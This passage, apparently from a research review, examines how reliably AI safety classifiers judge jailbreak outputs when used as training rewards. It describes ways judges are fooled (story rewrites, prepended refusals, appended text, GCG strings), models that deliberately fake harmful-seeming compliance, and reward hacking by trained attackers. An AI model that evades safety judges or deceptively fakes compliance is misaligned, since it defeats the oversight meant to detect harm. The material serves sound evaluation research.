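With 4.6% of answers harmful, the rates from the validation set predict a precision of about 23%, but the actual precision was 82%. The prevalence formula is still correct. The prediction was too low because the false positive rate, f, was 0.6% rather than the validation set's 16%. All eight judges rated 918 of the 1,040 answers harmless, and most of those were presumably plain refusals, which are easy to judge. A safer defender therefore need not make the attacker's reward unreliable. Precision may stay high if the defender's extra harmless answers are clear refusals, because f then falls along with the share of harmful answers, ρ. But f may not fall at all if the extra answers are the half-helpful kind that a penalty for needless refusals encourages.

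Much of the drop in recall from 97% to 56% may come from how each set was put together. Mazeika and colleagues chose validation answers for labelling so that the set included both answers their classifier had flagged and answers it had not. People judged similar shares of the unflagged answers harmful, about 2.5% in the validation set and 2.1% in the GCG set. But the GCG set had about 30 unflagged answers for every flagged one, while the validation set had fewer than one, so missed answers made up a much larger share of all the harmful answers in the GCG set. The 2.5% rests on about seven harmful answers, so the similarity between the two rates could be partly luck. Even so, the published recall of 97% would have been a poor guide to how much harm the classifier would catch from a defender that is rarely harmful.

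Llama Guard 3 tends to make the opposite mistake, flagging safe answers as harmful. On the 1,040 answers, it missed 3 harmful ones and wrongly flagged 20, giving a recall of 94% and a precision of 69%. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) checks the same classifier against two human raters on 97 answers. The classifier agreed with the raters on 94.8% of them, and in all five disagreements it flagged an answer that both raters considered safe. On text like this, Llama Guard 3's errors would therefore mostly reward the attacker, while the HarmBench classifier's would mostly reward the defender.

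### Scores and thresholds

Some training systems use the classifier's score as the reward instead of its yes/no verdict. Gao defines the score for a judge that answers "Yes" or "No" as

p_harm = p(Yes) / (p(Yes) + p(No))

where p(Yes) and p(No) are the probabilities the judge gives to the two words. A score is calibrated if it matches the frequency of harm, so that people consider nine in ten of the answers scored 0.9 to be harmful. *JailbreakBench* and most of the other tests here check only the verdict. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) examines calibration for guard models, another name for safety classifiers, under jailbreak attacks and across the different models that write the answers.

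When harmful answers become rarer, both the precision and the calibration of a classifier get worse. Suppose 40% of answers are harmful and a score of 0.9 is calibrated, meaning that 90% of answers with that score are harmful. The odds of harm are 0.67 to 1 before scoring and 9 to 1 at that score, so the score multiplies the odds by 13.5. If the defender improves until 2% of answers are harmful, and a score of 0.9 still multiplies the odds by 13.5, the odds at that score become 0.28 to 1. Only about 22% of the answers scored 0.9 are then harmful. A developer who set a threshold at the start of training would need to set it again.

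The grade at which an answer counts as a successful attack can strongly affect the measured success rate. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, a prompted judge graded answers from 1 to 5. Counting grades of 3 and above gave an attack success rate of 4.6%, while counting only the top grade gave 1.3% and lowered the kappa for agreement with people from 0.65 to 0.31. Another judge used a scale from 0 to 10, but its grades clustered at the two ends, so changing the cutoff moved the rate only between 5.6% and 6.2%.

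A reward based on scores clustered like these would be almost the same as a yes/no verdict. That reduces the danger from false positives that score higher than true positives, but at a small β even the difference between 0.97 and 0.99 matters.

### Changes of style

A judge can reach high agreement on unaltered text by relying on a superficial feature. For example, if 80% of the safe answers in a test set contain an apology, a judge that only looks for apologies will do well on it. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) give this example in *Safer or Luckier?* to explain why they altered their test answers as well as measuring agreement.

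Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, tested whether style alone changes a classifier's verdict. They took 100 examples from JailbreakBench, half harmful and half harmless, and had a language model rewrite the answers as bullet points, formal news and stories. People then labelled the rewritten answers without seeing the originals. Their labels matched the old ones for at least 99% of the examples in each style, so the rewriting had rarely changed whether an answer was harmful.

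Bullet points made all four classifiers slightly more accurate, and the news style had mixed effects. Stories caused the most errors. The HarmBench classifier missed 6 of the 50 harmful answers in their original form and 18 when they were rewritten as stories. WildGuard's misses rose from 1 to 6, and those of Google's ShieldGemma rose from 25 to 35. Llama Guard 3 missed only one harmful story, but its false positives rose from 6 to 9.

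The HarmBench classifier's results fit the possible shortcut described earlier, treating a list as a sign of compliance, though Eiras and colleagues did not test which features of the text it relies on. False positives also fell in the story style, from 11 to 7. The classifier seems to have become more likely to label any text harmless, with r falling from 0.88 to 0.64 and f from 0.22 to 0.14. The difference r − f, which sets the direction of learning in the analysis by Rad and colleagues, fell from 0.66 to 0.50 but remained well above zero. An attacker would still learn in the right direction, but the defender would not be penalised for about a third of its harmful stories.

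Each class has only 50 examples, so one answer moves a rate by two percentage points, and WildGuard's change amounts to five answers. The jump from 6 misses to 18 on the same 50 answers is harder to attribute to chance. JailbreakBench was also public before WildGuard, ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 3 came out, and Eiras and colleagues warn that these three models may have been trained on it or on similar data.

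### Harmless text around a harmful answer

Gao left the harmful text unchanged and added one of four harmless framings: a refusal before it, friendly remarks before and after it, an educational purpose, or a fictional setting. The test covered only the answers that each judge had correctly flagged beforehand.

| Judge | Correctly flagged answers tested | Changed by the refusal | Changed by at least one framing |
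|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | about 263 | 0.4% | 3.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 175 | 39% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47 | 83% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16 | 88% | 100% |

A further search used the HarmBench classifier's own score to choose among framings and changed its verdict in 1 of 15 cases. The paper's headline figure of "at most 6.7%" comes from this result. With only 15 cases, the true rate could be as high as about 32%, so the 3.4% from the larger test is more informative.

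The HarmBench classifier resists refusals because its developers expected answers that refuse and then comply, and included them in its training templates. Mazeika and colleagues also tested this pattern at release by having an uncensored model open with a refusal and then carry out the behaviour. Their classifier judged 95.7% of these answers correctly, compared with 89.0% for GPT-4 and 50.8% for the first Llama Guard. This is encouraging for anyone who can list the likely changes in advance, but it is little evidence of how well the classifier resists other changes.

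Gao concludes that researchers should prefer a dedicated safety classifier to a prompted judge, but the evidence comes from one classifier. Eiras and colleagues had already found that other classifiers could fail completely when harmless passages were added after an answer or on both sides of it. The table shows how many of the 50 harmful answers each classifier missed.

| Classifier | Unaltered | Harmless text before and after | Long harmless text after |
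|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 2 | 14 | 4 |
| ShieldGemma | 25 | 45 | 14 |
| WildGuard | 1 | 50 | 50 |

WildGuard was the most accurate of the four classifiers on unaltered text. With either addition, it labelled all 100 answers safe, both harmful and harmless, so r and f were both zero. Used as a reward, it would then give the attacker and the defender no information about harm. One of the additions made ShieldGemma more accurate. The effect therefore depends on the combination of classifier and text, and this table doesn't support a general ranking of robustness.

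The HarmBench classifier also became less resistant as Eiras and colleagues lengthened the appended text, and its miss rate rose from 12% to 94%. Gao's test could not have shown this, because the added remarks were short and the code scored only the first 512 tokens of each answer.

Two people checked whether 80 of Gao's altered answers were still harmful. They agreed on 75, and a review of the other five found harm in all of them. In two of those five, the opening refusal had misled one of the human annotators as well, so anyone collecting human labels should tell annotators to read past the first sentence.

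### Apologies and pairwise judges

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested judges that compare two answers, as the judge of Paulus and colleagues does, but they used general chat models instead of fine-tuned classifiers. They tested 11 models from five families on 2,303 pairs of answers to 576 prompts about misinformation, self-harm, toxicity, sexual content and child abuse material. Three people had labelled each pair.

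In one test, each judge compared an answer with a copy that had an apology added at the front. The two were equally safe, so a sound judge would declare a tie, or at least choose each equally often. GPT-4 Turbo chose the copy with the apology more often than the original by 97 percentage points, and GPT-4o did so by 83. Command R chose the original more often, by 49 points, while the larger Command R Plus was almost neutral.

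This test exaggerates the problem because the two answers are nearly identical, which leaves the judge no other basis for choosing. In the other test, which is closer to real use, the judge compared answers from two different models, and Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant added the apology to all of one model's answers. The apology changed that model's win rate by at most 15 points, and by more than two points for nine of the 11 judges. The order of the two answers often mattered more, with shifts of up to 29 points.

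Judges that agreed more with people were not reliably better at ignoring apologies, and neither were larger models. Combining several judges into a jury reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it. All 11 models are now old, so the effects may differ in size for current judges. The cause of the bias probably still applies, because chatbots still tend to apologise when they refuse, and any judge trained on their answers has been exposed to that link.

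If a defender earns reward by winning comparisons, a needless apology could raise its score without making its answers safer. A trainer can largely cancel the effect of answer order by asking for each verdict twice, with the answers swapped the second time, but this doesn't remove the effect of the apology.

### Changes to the prompt and to the policy

An attacker in training writes prompts, so tests that alter the prompt are closer to its situation. In *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) wrote 538 risky questions in Chinese. They then used 21 labelled transformations, such as swapped characters and mixed scripts, to produce 8,877 altered versions. Four recent models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2.5, answered them all, so any change in the answers came from the models and not from a researcher editing text.

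Depending on the model, 0.9% to 3.4% of answers to the original questions were unsafe, compared with 11.7% to 30.1% of answers to the altered ones. Yang and colleagues then ran seven automated judges on the answers. No judge had both the highest recall and the lowest false-positive rate on the altered questions. Two transformations based on acrostics, where the first characters of successive lines spell out a message, lowered the recall of all seven.

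The weakness shared by the seven judges matters because a common remedy for reward hacking is to combine several judges, which does not help when they all miss the same thing. However, the study's labels call for some caution. A group of models produced them and three experts checked samples, so a mistake that the labelling models share with the judges could go unnoticed and make the judges look better than they are.

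Changing the policy that a classifier applies has had mixed results. On a set of prompts that OpenAI had labelled under its own rules, Inan and colleagues raised Llama Guard's score from 0.837 to 0.872 by giving it those rules and a few examples. A later, broader study, *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026), tested 13 general and safety-specific judges with new information and with different definitions of safety. The judges could learn from new information, but they were unlikely to change their verdicts when the context or definition conflicted with their existing standard of safety. A team that edits a classifier's category list and then uses that classifier to train a defender may therefore still be rewarding the defender under the old rules.

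### Optimising against the classifier's weights

White-box optimisation uses a model's weights to calculate which changes to the input would move its output. It is a much stronger test than trying a few framings. Gao ran one such method, GCG, against the HarmBench classifier, adding a 20-token string to each of 30 harmful answers that the classifier had confidently flagged. With little compute, GCG changed 21 of the 30 verdicts to harmless (70%, 95% confidence interval 54% to 86%). More compute would probably raise the rate.

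So the classifier misjudges some answers that are very close to ones it judges correctly and confidently. But a policy in training has access only to its rewards, not to the classifier's weights. In the nine cases where the method failed, the classifier's harm score ended between 0.93 and 1.0, almost unchanged. A policy near one of those answers would get almost no signal to learn from.

### Which of these changes training could produce

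Every test of altered text measures the error caused by a change that a researcher chose. These tests don't show whether a policy would make that change or a different one that nobody has tried, though the KL penalty suggests which changes are more likely.

An ordinary change of style that fools a classifier some of the time is a more realistic worry for training than a strange string that fools it most of the time. If the reference model gives each token of the 20-token string a probability of 1 in 10,000, the whole string has a probability of 10^-80. Even the factor of 5 × 10^21 worked out earlier for β = 0.02 leaves it practically impossible, unless an enormous number of other strings work equally well. But a harmful answer told as a story, with an initial probability of 1 in 1,000, would make up about 96% of the policy's output with a reward advantage of 1, even at the much larger β of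 0.1.

For training to produce these changes, they must also earn a higher reward. Eiras and colleagues consider an adversary who hides harmful answers from the judge, as someone evading a safety filter would. In attacker-defender training, only the defender can gain from this, and only if the disguised answer earns more than a real refusal. Opening with an apology that the classifier mistakes for a refusal could help it earn more. If the HarmBench classifier misses harm when answers are written as stories, the attacker will learn to avoid prompts that lead to stories.

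Tests of altered text have mostly looked for these false negatives. Gao altered only answers that were truly harmful. Eiras and colleagues also altered harmless ones, but none of their changes raised a classifier's false-positive rate by more than six points. Mazeika and colleagues tested random harmless paragraphs, and their classifier was right on 98% of them, but an attacker has little reason to ask for such text. An attacker would benefit from a harmless answer that looks like compliance. The closest test of this uses the 100 lookalike examples in JailbreakBench, on which the HarmBench classifier did badly even though the text was unaltered.

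## Human audits of what attacks produce

The tests so far used text that researchers had chosen or altered. In an audit, researchers attack real chat models, collect the answers and ask people which ones are harmful. These answers are much closer to the text a judge scores when training an attacker, although the model under attack is not trained between attempts.

### 6,642 answers and four judges

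*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports the largest audit. Schwinn and colleagues used 100 HarmBench behaviours to attack four models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 32B, and two Gemma models with 1 billion and 27 billion parameters. Direct prompting, the simplest of their five attacks, sends the request as written. Best-of-N sends randomly altered copies of the request until a judge flags an answer. GCG, the automatic token search mentioned earlier, looks for a string that makes the model likely to begin its answer by agreeing. GCG-REINFORCE instead samples whole answers, has a judge score them, and looks for a string that raises the scores.

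People then labelled 6,642 answers on the five-level scale described earlier. The team compared these labels with the verdicts of four judges, including the HarmBench classifier and JailJudge, a model fine-tuned to grade answers to attacks.

For the main comparison, Schwinn and colleagues kept equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers for each of the 20 combinations of model and attack, leaving 2,746 answers on which guessing would be right half the time. Many of the judges did little better. With direct prompting, the HarmBench classifier was right on 45% of the Llama answers and 58% of those from the larger Gemma model. Each combination has about 137 answers on average, so the margin of error is roughly eight points either way, and neither figure is clearly different from 50%. The gap between them is slightly larger than chance would usually produce, but both figures were picked from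 a large table.

Moving the threshold between harmful and harmless would not have helped much. JailJudge's AUROC on the Llama answers ranged from 0.48 for GCG-REINFORCE to 0.64 for GCG. The judges' scores had no consistent relation to the five human grades, even when averaged across several judges. Larger models' answers were slightly easier to judge than smaller models'.

Schwinn and colleagues conclude that judges under attack perform, on average, no better than a coin flip. That average depends on which answers the team chose to label, so it may not hold for everything an attacker and a defender write. If it did, a classifier's reward would be useless.

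### Which answers people labelled

StrongREJECT, another automated judge, had already flagged all the labelled answers as harmful, so they were not a random sample. On a set of such answers that was half harmful and half harmless, StrongREJECT would score exactly 50% however good it was, because it flagged all of them. Any judge that makes similar mistakes will also score badly.

Suppose an attack produces 1,000 harmless answers, of which 800 are plain refusals and 200 are evasive answers that look like compliance. The illustrative judge from the theory above catches 97% of harmful answers and flags 15% of harmless ones, so it flags 150 of these 1,000. Suppose all 150 are evasive answers. With equal weight on harmful and harmless answers, the judge's accuracy is 91%. If a filter like StrongREJECT removes the 800 refusals, the judge still flags the same 150 answers, but now out of 200, and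 its accuracy falls to 61% even though none of its verdicts have changed.

Balancing the classes does not affect AUROC, but the filter can lower it by removing the harmless answers that are easiest to recognise.

A smaller audit of a single automated grader had a similar result. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards* (2026) studied chat models protected by several defences at once. The grader judged each answer five times, and one person who could not see the verdicts then labelled 618 answers. Where the five judgments had split, the person agreed with the grader on 192 of 341 answers (56%), which is no better than chance given how often each of them reported a breach. Where the five had been unanimous, the person agreed with the grader on 63 of 80 randomly chosen answers (79%). The paper says its overall figures describe this deliberately difficult sample, not the full collection of answers,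 and the same caution applies to the chance-level agreement.

*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) tests recent models on dangerous requests about biology, chemistry, cyberattacks, explosives and radiological weapons, and its automated verdicts were much more accurate. For Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the team sampled equal numbers of flagged and unflagged answers. A panel of three automated evaluators agreed with people on 89.0% of the 600 labelled answers in total.

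| Answers that people labelled | Number | Agreement with automated judges |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by StrongREJECT, then balanced | 2,746 | about 55% on average |
| One grader's five judgments split | 341 | 56% |
| The same grader's five judgments unanimous | 80 | 79% |
| Flagged and unflagged answers | 600 | 89% |

The rows differ in their judges, models under attack and labellers as well as their sampling, so the table can't show how much of the gap comes from selection. But selection alone could produce a gap of this size, and near-chance accuracy on a filtered sample does not contradict the figures above 80% or 90% from ordinary benchmark text.

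An audit that labels only flagged answers also can't find the filter's misses. The two audits that included unflagged answers found more misses than false alarms. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, the panel wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless answers and missed 23.6% of harmful ones. Those rates imply about 8 false alarms, 58 misses and a precision of about 96%. The miss rate was highest in biology (33%) and lowest in cyberattacks (11.4%), while the false alarm rate was highest in chemistry (7.6%). In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards*, the grader made 60 false alarms and 152 misses, so it understated the success of the attacks.

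Neither audit tested the kind of safety classifier usually used in training, so the 96% figure doesn't apply to the HarmBench classifier or WildGuard.

### Where a hard subset matters

The filtered answers still matter for training, because a successful attacker produces more and more of them. With recall r and false-positive rate f, accuracy on a balanced set is (1 + r − f)/2. An accuracy of 58% therefore means r exceeds f by 0.16, and 45% means r is 0.10 below f. Rad and colleagues showed that learning goes in the wrong direction when r is below f.

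Early in training, the attacker mostly gets plain refusals, which a classifier can tell from harmful answers fairly easily. The difference r − f over all the answers is therefore well above zero, and the attacker learns to avoid refusals. Later, once refusals are rare, most answers are either truly harmful or only look harmful. If the judge can't tell these apart, its reward doesn't favor real harm.

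The audit is also a fair test of the common precaution of having a second judge check whatever the first one flags. With StrongREJECT as the first judge, the second judge's verdicts would have added very little. Another pair might work better, but two judges that each do well on a benchmark may still be a poor check on each other.

The preprint's figures leave it unclear how common the false positives were. It reports 1,437 harmful answers and gives their share as 78%, but 1,437 is 22% of 6,642. The balanced set has 1,373 answers of each kind, so the smaller class must have had at least that many. A smaller class of 1,437 would fit, but it could have been either the harmful or the harmless answers. StrongREJECT's precision on these attacks was therefore either about 22% or about 78%. Schwinn and colleagues remark that harmfulness was already relatively high when the attacks began, which fits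 78% better. A recount of their public labels could settle the matter.

### Harm over the course of an attack

Schwinn and colleagues found that human-rated harm stayed roughly level as attacks progressed, though it should rise if attacks work by eliciting more harmful content. The judges' scores and accuracy didn't rise consistently either. The team suggests that attacks may be optimizing for quirks of the judge.

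The flat curve may simply reflect the filter, as the paper's appendix partly acknowledges. Since people labelled only flagged answers, the curve shows the share of flagged answers that were harmful, which is StrongREJECT's precision. It doesn't show how many answers were harmful in total. Suppose StrongREJECT flags 50 of 1,000 answers early in an attack and 500 of 1,000 later, and 60% of the flagged answers are harmful both times. The number of harmful answers among those flagged rises from 30 to 300, but the audited curve stays flat.

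The theory of selection also predicts a flat curve when a judge gives yes/no rewards. A falling curve would suggest that false positives were scoring higher than real successes, or that the attack had moved into text the judge classifies less accurately. The audit shows no consistent fall. This is mildly reassuring, but only about searches over prompts, because a trained attacker or defender can move much further from its starting point.

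*Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* had already proposed that attacks mainly stop a model from refusing and do little to make its answers more harmful once it complies. The results in the appendix favour this idea. If it is right, most of an attacker's early progress in training will be real, but apparent progress after refusals become rare may not be.

Best-of-N is the clearest case of false success, because it makes many attempts and needs the judge to flag only one. If the judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers and each attempt is independent, 100 attempts produce at least one false flag 87% of the time, even if the model never gives a harmful answer. On the 1-billion-parameter Gemma model, Best-of-N had the highest attack success rate before correction, but the lowest after Schwinn and colleagues multiplied each attack's rate by the judge's precision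 on that attack. They recommend collecting several flagged answers per behaviour instead of stopping at the first.

This ranking comes from Gemma, the smallest of the four models. The correction removes false successes but doesn't add back the harmful answers that the judge missed. However, a single flag from a sampling attack such as Best-of-N was weak evidence on the other three models too.

### Can a biased judge still rank models?

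Developers sometimes accept that a judge's absolute figures are wrong and use them only for comparison. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* cautions against treating its measured rates of unsafe answers as precise, but describes its judges as stable enough to grade systems relative to each other. The developers compare each system with a fixed reference under the same conditions, hoping that part of the judges' error is common to both and cancels out.

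That works to the extent that the judge makes similar errors on both systems. Suppose two defenders each give harmful answers 5% of the time, and the judge catches 90% of those. If it wrongly flags 15% of one defender's harmless answers and 30% of the other's, their reported attack success rates are 19% and 33%, even though both give harmful answers equally often.

Schwinn and colleagues found that judge accuracy depended on the combination of attack and model. Direct prompting was among the hardest attacks to judge on Llama 3.1 8B but considerably easier to judge on the larger Gemma. Their figures for single combinations are too noisy to show how large such differences usually are, but they are reason enough not to assume that a judge's errors cancel out when models are compared. Plotting the attack success rate over attacker-defender training also compares different models, because the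 defender changes during training. Its style may be quite different by the end, so part of an apparent improvement could be a change in the judge's error rate.

Among the audited attacks, GCG-REINFORCE is the closest to training with reinforcement learning. It uses a learning rule from reinforcement learning, with a judge's scores as feedback, but it changes only a string in the prompt, not the weights of the model that answers. The audit also left out models defended by adversarial training, which Schwinn and colleagues list as a limitation. They note that one defence, Circuit Breakers, trains a model to produce near-meaningless text when unsafe content comes up, and that this text may be even harder to judge. Because the audit included no attacker or defender trained with reinforcement learning, its error rates can't be assumed to apply to such models.

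### Judges that are wrong together

To find out whether the four judges made the same mistakes, Schwinn and colleagues measured how often each judge was right on answers that the other three got wrong. Each judge was right on between 17% and 30% of these answers, compared with a little over half of all answers. When one of the other three was right, each judge was right 34% to 45% of the time. If the judges' mistakes had been independent, each judge's accuracy would have been about the same regardless of how many of the others were right.

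The team also measured how strongly the judges agreed, using a score of

S = 1 − H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

and p is the share of judges that call an answer harmful. With four judges, a unanimous verdict scores 1, a three-to-one split 0.19, and an even split 0. A high score turned out to be a poor sign of accuracy. For several of the 100 behaviours, the judges were nearly unanimous and yet consistently disagreed with people. A trainer who sees several judges agree on the reward therefore can't take that as confirmation.

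Schwinn and colleagues turned these results into two datasets. JudgeStressTest contains 971 answers, about 35% of a balanced set of 2,746, that at most one of the four judges labelled correctly. Four independent judges, each right 55% of the time, would do that badly on only about 24%. The dataset should be useful for testing new judges, but its human labels probably contain more mistakes than those in the full collection. If a human label is mistaken, every judge that classifies the answer correctly is counted as wrong, so the answer is likely to end up in the dataset. A second human reading would make it much more valuable.

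ReliableBench consists of the 41 behaviours on which the judges did best. Their average accuracy on these was 70%, compared with 57% on all 100 behaviours according to the text (53% in the matching figure's caption). Part of the gain is probably luck. If each behaviour contributes about 27 balanced answers, its measured accuracy is uncertain by roughly 5 to 10 points, depending on how much the judges' mistakes overlap. Picking the best 41 from 100 equally difficult behaviours would then show a gain of about 5 to 9 points by chance. Schwinn and colleagues found a similar pattern across attacks and models, which suggests that some behaviours really are easier to judge, but new answers to the same 41 would be a better test.

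Even with that help, the judges were wrong on three in ten of the filtered answers to the easiest behaviours. Drawing seed requests only from behaviours like these would probably make the rewards in attacker-defender training more accurate, but the defender would get no practice on the requests where harm is hardest to recognise, and it may need practice on those most.

### Compliant openings with nothing behind them

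Zhang, Chen and colleagues give a detailed example of a false positive in *Activation Approximations Can Incur Safety Vulnerabilities Even in Aligned LLMs* (2025), a study of whether methods for running models faster make them less safe. An attack hid the question "How to launder money" in a word puzzle and asked the model to solve the puzzle and answer step by step. The model began by enthusiastically promising a detailed plan. Its first two steps solved the puzzle, the third warned that money laundering is illegal, and the fourth suggested seeing a financial adviser. The HarmBench classifier labeled the answer harmful.

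This reverses the refuse-then-comply pattern that the classifier handles well. The answer was also written in numbered steps, much like the numbered refusal imagined earlier. One example can't show which feature caused the mistake or how often it happens. Zhang and colleagues considered the mistake serious enough to label 120 more answers from the same attack by hand and fine-tune the classifier on them before relying on its verdicts.

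An attacker could learn to exploit this error without any sophistication, by finding a kind of puzzle that makes the defender agree eagerly before declining. A defender that is also learning would probably drop the eager opening, but against a fixed defender the attacker could keep getting the reward indefinitely.

Complete gibberish seems to be less of a problem for this classifier. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues pushed an approximation so far that Llama 3.1 8B could barely produce language, and its perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text) rose from 8 to 206. The retuned classifier then counted almost no attacks as successful. At milder settings, where the text still made sense, it counted up to 57% as successful.

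### Harmful-sounding answers that don't work

A detailed answer can also be useless. Mei, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *"Not Aligned" is Not "Malicious"*, called such answers hallucinations and described several kinds. A model asked for hateful text may argue against hatred. Models may also begin to answer a request and then drift to another subject, give factually wrong instructions, or become repetitive and incoherent. In one example, the user supplied bomb-making instructions and asked for the temperature at one step. The model gave a wrong figure, and the HarmBench classifier counted the attack as a success.

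Mei and colleagues had two groups of experts review 200 answers. The HarmBench classifier caught 70 of the 90 harmful ones and wrongly flagged 40 of the 110 harmless ones, for a recall of 78% and a precision of 64%. The team's own evaluator, BabyBLUE, starts with the HarmBench classifier and runs further checks on whatever it flags, such as comparing technical claims with experts' reference answers and running generated code in an isolated environment. BabyBLUE reduced the false positives from 40 to 11, while its misses rose from 20 to 22. Because the later checks run only on flagged answers, this design can't recover harmful answers that the first classifier misses.

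Half of the 200 answers came from a dataset the team built to include hard-to-detect hallucinations, so 64% is probably lower than the classifier's precision on ordinary requests. The models are also old. A more lasting result comes from comparing attacks on that dataset. When the team sent requests to Mistral 7B directly, the success rate was 15% according to both the HarmBench classifier and BabyBLUE. Under a version of GCG, it was 57% according to the HarmBench classifier and 31% according to BabyBLUE. Under PAIR, in which a chat model keeps rewriting the prompt, the figures were 47% and 31%. These rates come from automated evaluators, but they suggest that the attacks cause many of the useless answers, perhaps because a strange prompt makes the model write worse.

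Whether the HarmBench classifier was mistaken depends on the standard. HarmBench's rules count attempts that contain errors, so the classifier is right to flag a wrong bomb recipe. Mei and colleagues asked whether the answer would help someone do harm. *A Coin Flip for Safety* grades compliance, as HarmBench does, so a fluent, confident recipe that could never work belongs near the top of its scale. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) uses a similar standard and counts attacks that people labelled "partially successful" as positives.

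The precision figures in the coin-flip audit may therefore overstate how often flagged responses are actually dangerous. The compliance standard has some merit for training a defender, since a developer would rather the defender refuse than try and fail to write a bomb recipe. But an attacker rewarded by that standard gets no extra reward for finding prompts that produce working instructions, and it may be credited with success against a defender that can't provide any.

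### Models that only pretend to comply

Some models deliberately give answers that sound harmful but contain flaws that make them useless. Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) studied these answers in *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*. In one, the reasoning model QwQ-32B describes how to make Neuroxin-9 and Cyanide-12, two chemicals that don't exist.

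Panfilov and colleagues gave more than 80 models a set of plainly harmful requests and three options: refuse, comply, or pretend to comply by giving a fake answer. Many preferred faking an answer to refusing. In Google's Gemini family, this was more common in newer and larger models, while GPT-5 and Kimi-K2 almost never did it. Across all the models, the preference was not reliably related to general ability. The researchers looked for a cause in preference training, step-by-step reasoning and a general tendency to lie, but found no significant link to any of them.

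The three-way choice is artificial because the prompt suggests faking and gives an example of it. But Panfilov and colleagues cite red-team studies from OpenAI and Anthropic that describe similar behavior in models that were not offered these options. The model appears to go along with an attack but gives an answer that stays within policy, and the automated evaluation counts the attack as a success.

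To test the judges, the team told each model to write a convincing fake, removed outright refusals, and had the judges score the rest. The judges included the HarmBench classifier, WildGuard, Llama Guard, ShieldGemma and JailJudge, along with versions of the JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT judges that used GPT-5-mini. Fakes from more capable models fooled the judges more often, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fooled every judge. The first Llama Guard did best, which the team attributes to its missing a great deal of real harm. StrongREJECT is designed to separate compliance from accuracy, but this did not improve its results. Today's models are more capable than those of 2025, so if the trend has continued, their fakes are probably even harder to detect.

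A judge that labels a fake harmful answer "harmful" is mistaken only if the fake is harmless, and a model told to write a fake may write the real thing. Panfilov and colleagues checked this with linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations instead of its text. On mathematics problems with checkable answers, the probes could distinguish deliberately wrong answers from correct ones, and they gave the fake harmful answers readings similar to those for the deliberate mistakes. This is good evidence that the models were being deceptive, but weaker evidence that every fake was safe, since a recipe with one deliberate error can still teach someone something useful.

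Suppose the defender in a training run has this habit. Each fake earns the attacker a full reward and penalises the defender as much as a working recipe would, so the attacker learns to look for prompts that produce fakes. If refusals earn the defender more than fakes do, it should gradually stop faking and refuse, which may be a good outcome for the defender. Until then, the attack success rate overstates the danger, and an attacker that specialises in provoking fakes has learned little about finding real weaknesses.

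Human labels don't automatically solve the problem. Panfilov and colleagues point out that people without the relevant expertise can't check a chemical recipe from a current model either. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* reports that answers to attack prompts were harder for both trained annotators and automated judges to assess, particularly when the answers were encoded, told as stories or otherwise unusually formatted. It adds that disagreement among people limits how closely any judge can match human labels. An ordinary reader can usually tell that the money-laundering answer gives no actual plan, but recognizing that Neuroxin-9 doesn't exist takes a chemist or someone with time to look it up. Experts are expensive enough that Mei and colleagues' review covered only 200 answers.

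## Reports from training runs

Papers on training an attacker or a defender against a judge sometimes describe a reward that kept rising while the text got worse. Researchers call this reward hacking, but the term covers two different failures. In the first, the classifier mislabels the text, for instance by calling a harmless answer harmful, and only this failure is evidence of lost accuracy. In the second, the classifier is right but the reward favors the wrong behavior. For example, a defender may be rewarded for refusing every request because the classifier correctly labels its refusals safe.

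A reader can distinguish a fault in the reward from a classifier error by checking the answer against the question the classifier was trained to answer. In the earlier example, an attacker who wants a keylogger gets a racist tirade and is rewarded for it. This is a fault in the reward if Llama Guard is the judge, since it was trained to judge whether text is unsafe, but a classifier error if the judge is the HarmBench classifier, which was trained to judge whether the answer carries out the requested behavior.

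Some cases are hard to classify because people disagree about the policy. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the 8-billion-parameter version scores an F1 of 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode on ToxicChat, a set of labelled prompts. On another set, Aegis, it scores 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. The same verdict on controversial text can therefore be correct under one set of labels and wrong under another. The report's average of 90.0 for English prompts uses the better mode for each benchmark. With a single mode throughout, as a training run would normally use, the average is about 86 for either mode.

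### An attacker that drifts from the request

*Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of an attacker's reward going wrong. Its system, EvoSafety, trains an attacker with 7 billion parameters and a smaller defence model that writes a warning to put before the attacker's prompt. A third model, which is not trained, answers the prompt, and Qwen3Guard scores the answer 0 if safe, 0.5 if controversial and 1 if unsafe.

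When this score was the attacker's only reward, it rose steadily while the prompts lost their connection to the requests they were meant to disguise. In the paper's example, the request was for someone's social security number, but the attacker's prompt contained only rules for formatting the response.

The paper gives two explanations for this, which point to different failures. The main text says that answers can earn a high reward while departing from the intent of the request. That would be a badly specified reward, since Qwen3Guard checks whether an answer is unsafe, whatever its subject. The appendix instead attributes this to overfitting to the evaluator, which would be classifier error, because the evaluator gives high scores even when a prompt does not reliably produce harmful answers.

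Qwen3Guard was accurate throughout if most of the answers were harmful but off topic, and badly wrong if most were empty templates. The published evidence doesn't show which is true. It consists of one example and two curves, one for the reward and one for how well the prompts keep their intent, and neither curve measures whether the answers were harmful.

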